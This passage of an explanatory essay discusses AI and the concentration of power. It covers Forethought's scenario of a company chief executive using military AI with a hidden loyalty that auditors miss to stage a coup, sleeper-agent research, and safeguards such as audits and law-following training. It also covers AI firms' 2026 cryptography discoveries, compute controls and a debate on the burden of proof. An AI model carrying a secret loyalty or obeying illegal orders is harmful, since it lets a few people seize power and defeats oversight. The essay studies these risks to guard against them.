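3. An army that fears a foreign rival hurriedly buys the company's AI to control robots and drones. Its auditors have weaker AI than the company does, so they miss the hidden loyalty.
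4. The machines replace part of the army. They need not replace all of it, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.
5. The chief executive orders a coup. The machines obey, and strikes have little effect because AI can do the strikers' work.
6. He replaces the people who helped him.

The last step would remove the danger, which most dictators face, of being overthrown by colleagues they depend on. Robespierre fell because his colleagues in the Convention, whose support he still needed, feared that he would turn on them. A ruler with an obedient AI workforce might be able to govern without such colleagues.

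A president could more openly insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI obey him personally, and a war or other emergency would make it easier to deploy the systems before anyone had checked them properly. A small group with far better hacking tools than everyone else could take over an army's existing robots. Someone who controlled automated factories could build a private force quickly, without the thousands of workers who would normally reveal the plan.

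All these routes require much more capable AI than existed when the report came out in April 2025, and most require armies to hand over many of their weapons to it. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but Forethought describes such deception as currently basic and easy to discover. An AI could also be a better check than a person, because a well-trained one might refuse every illegal order, while Stalin's police obeyed terrible ones. But a few engineers and their managers would decide what the AI refused, a decision that thousands of soldiers each made for themselves in the past.

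The report proposes safeguards against each source of danger.

| Danger | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader | Train it to follow the law, and let no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup |
| AI with a secret loyalty | Let independent auditors examine the model and its training data, and buy military AI from several developers |
| A few people with exclusive access to the best AI | Share its abilities with other institutions, log how people use it, and avoid a single national project unless it is needed to reduce other risks |

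A would-be ruler could remove some of these protections, but others would be harder to remove because another organisation would have to agree, as with a contract between a government and an AI supplier. Forethought also expects many potential usurpers to be opportunists, who would never try to seize power without an easy opening.

Sharing powerful AI creates a different danger, since more people could misuse it or lose control of it. Forethought proposes a compromise that would keep the most dangerous abilities from the public but give many people in the company, the legislature and oversight bodies access to them. This would probably make a coup harder.

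These safeguards would also block most pivotal acts. An AI trained to obey the law would refuse to destroy other companies' chips, and a developer that shared its abilities would no longer have an unmatched advantage. A developer that keeps the option of a pivotal act has to leave out some of the best protections against a coup, and outsiders could not tell whether it was preparing a pivotal act or a coup.

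### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

A case from December 2026 gives some evidence about how AI companies behave when they alone have a powerful capability. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. Both are moving their systems to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses.

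VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the matter had been developing since the summer and stayed secret for months. The AI companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American secrets and breaks foreign codes, that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work. VandeHei could not establish whether they all did, but Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused. The NSA was also considering rules that could require security clearances for such research and let the agency see the findings first.

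As far as outsiders can tell, neither company used its discovery against anyone. That counts against the idea that private owners will always exploit a strategic advantage. But the companies gave up fairly little by holding back. Attacking encryption would have been a serious crime, they needed their customers' trust, and the weaknesses were apparently not ready to use. A company able to overpower its own government would face a very different choice. These cases are also a biased sample, because a company that found a weakness and quietly exploited it would not have issued a statement.

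Two companies made similar discoveries at about the same time, so neither could have relied on being the only one for long. This is a problem for any plan in which one careful developer keeps a dangerous ability to itself while it decides what to do.

Telling the government gave the companies an outside check, but the public could not see how well it worked. The NSA has its own reason to keep weaknesses secret, since it can use them for spying. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that even Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery through classified channels. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy. VandeHei praises the government's handling of the problem but also reports that the administration has rejected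 or pulled back several unreleased models in what he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". Secrecy may well have been right while people replaced the vulnerable systems, but it left a few companies and officials to decide when everyone else would find out.

### Lock-in and the loss of outside rivals

No revolutionary government has achieved complete lock-in, partly because founders die. Forethought warns that someone who took power with AI might stay in control indefinitely by leaving AI systems to preserve and pursue his goals even after he died. If he ruled the leading country in AI, he might also be able to control the other countries.

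In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered what would happen if a tyranny had no foreign rivals. He argued that totalitarian governments weaken partly because their people and leaders can see that freer countries are richer. East Germans, for example, could watch West German television. Rivals also force a government to keep its economy and weapons up to date. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its subjects would have no better country to envy or escape to. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

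Several historical cases support him. Vietnam's army ended the Khmer Rouge's rule in Cambodia, and a coalition drove Napoleon's occupiers out of the Rhineland. But foreign enemies can also help a dictator, as the Bay of Pigs invasion helped Castro silence his critics. A world government would have no foreign enemies to use as an excuse for repression, and it could still break up from within.

Nobody can test Caplan's argument directly, because history has no example of a state without neighbours. The argument is much stronger for a ruler with obedient AI than for an ordinary dictator, because governments usually break up from within when officials and soldiers stop obeying. It is weaker against a treaty that only limits chips, because the members would keep their own armies and courts and could leave or resist if the inspectors tried to take over.

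### Whether controls would concentrate more power than they prevent

In 2023 a critic argued that draconian controls on computing power would probably create more risk of an irreversible catastrophe than they removed. People who want to slow AI down often describe a choice between a large risk of extinction and a delay that hardly matters in the long run, but the critic objected that the choice depends on how governments would impose the delay. Whoever controlled the world's supply of computing would have power over everyone who needed it, and a leader in a country where democracy was already weakening could use that power to stay in office permanently. The critic thought a permanent tyranny could involve so much suffering that it was worse than extinction.

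Supporters of controls often compare AI chips with uranium. Inspectors can track uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it produces. But AI chips have many uses, so officials who want to stop only the dangerous ones have to look at what people do with the chips. One critic spent months looking for a technical method that would catch the worst uses and protect everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

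The main reply is that power will also become concentrated if governments do nothing. Davidson expects the advantages of scale to leave perhaps one huge AI project in China and a few in the United States. He thinks the companies might keep their best systems to themselves to speed up their research, and that other democracies might get access only with the US government's permission. A fair assessment therefore has to compare the power of a control agency with the power that a few companies and governments would otherwise gain.

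Much depends on whether the people enforcing the controls can use advanced AI themselves. The critic's argument is very strong against an agency that ran the only large data centres, because it would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. David Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns against building superintelligence, would instead get rid of the giant data centres, the recent AI chips and the most advanced ways of making them. People would keep ordinary computers, and no agency would have a stockpile to misuse. Governments would still have to search for hidden chips, and the world would give up the benefits of advanced AI, but this would leave much less power in anyone's hands.

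Davidson wants democracies to prepare an agreement with China on a coordinated AI pause, because a pause may become necessary and there would be too little time to negotiate one during a crisis. He does not think now is necessarily the time to pause AI altogether.

### Who has to prove their case

Krueger defended his proposal in two interviews in April and June 2026 with a sceptic, Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* Krueger thinks that human extinction is more likely than not on the current course. Mattila accepts strict international controls on nuclear weapons but does not yet see how software could threaten everyone in the same way. He writes that when basic freedoms are at stake, "the burden of proof falls on the interventionist".

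Krueger replied that nobody can predict exactly how a catastrophe would happen. He asked Mattila to imagine a world in which AI runs factories, armies and governments because any organisation that keeps people in charge loses to competitors that don't. By that stage, he said, no single person could shut the AI down. Mattila doubted that AI would reach every poor or isolated society, but he found part of the account more convincing when he thought about how many personal choices he and others already left to ChatGPT.

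Krueger also denied that carrying on is the cautious option. "Why would we gamble with our future in this way?" he asked. In his view, AI companies are the ones taking drastic action that affects everybody, so they should have to show that it is safe. Mattila sees the companies as going about lawful business until the government interferes. More evidence about AI would narrow this disagreement but might not end it, because Krueger and Mattila have different ideas of what counts as leaving things alone.

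The evidence required for an action could instead depend on how hard the action is to undo, whoever takes it. A law that made companies report large training runs would need only a plausible danger, since a legislature could repeal it. Destroying every advanced chip would need much better evidence, because rebuilding the industry would take years. A secret, irreversible act by one company would need the best evidence, which the company could hardly provide because nobody outside could examine its reasons beforehand. The same standard would apply to a company that wanted to train an AI it might not be able to control.
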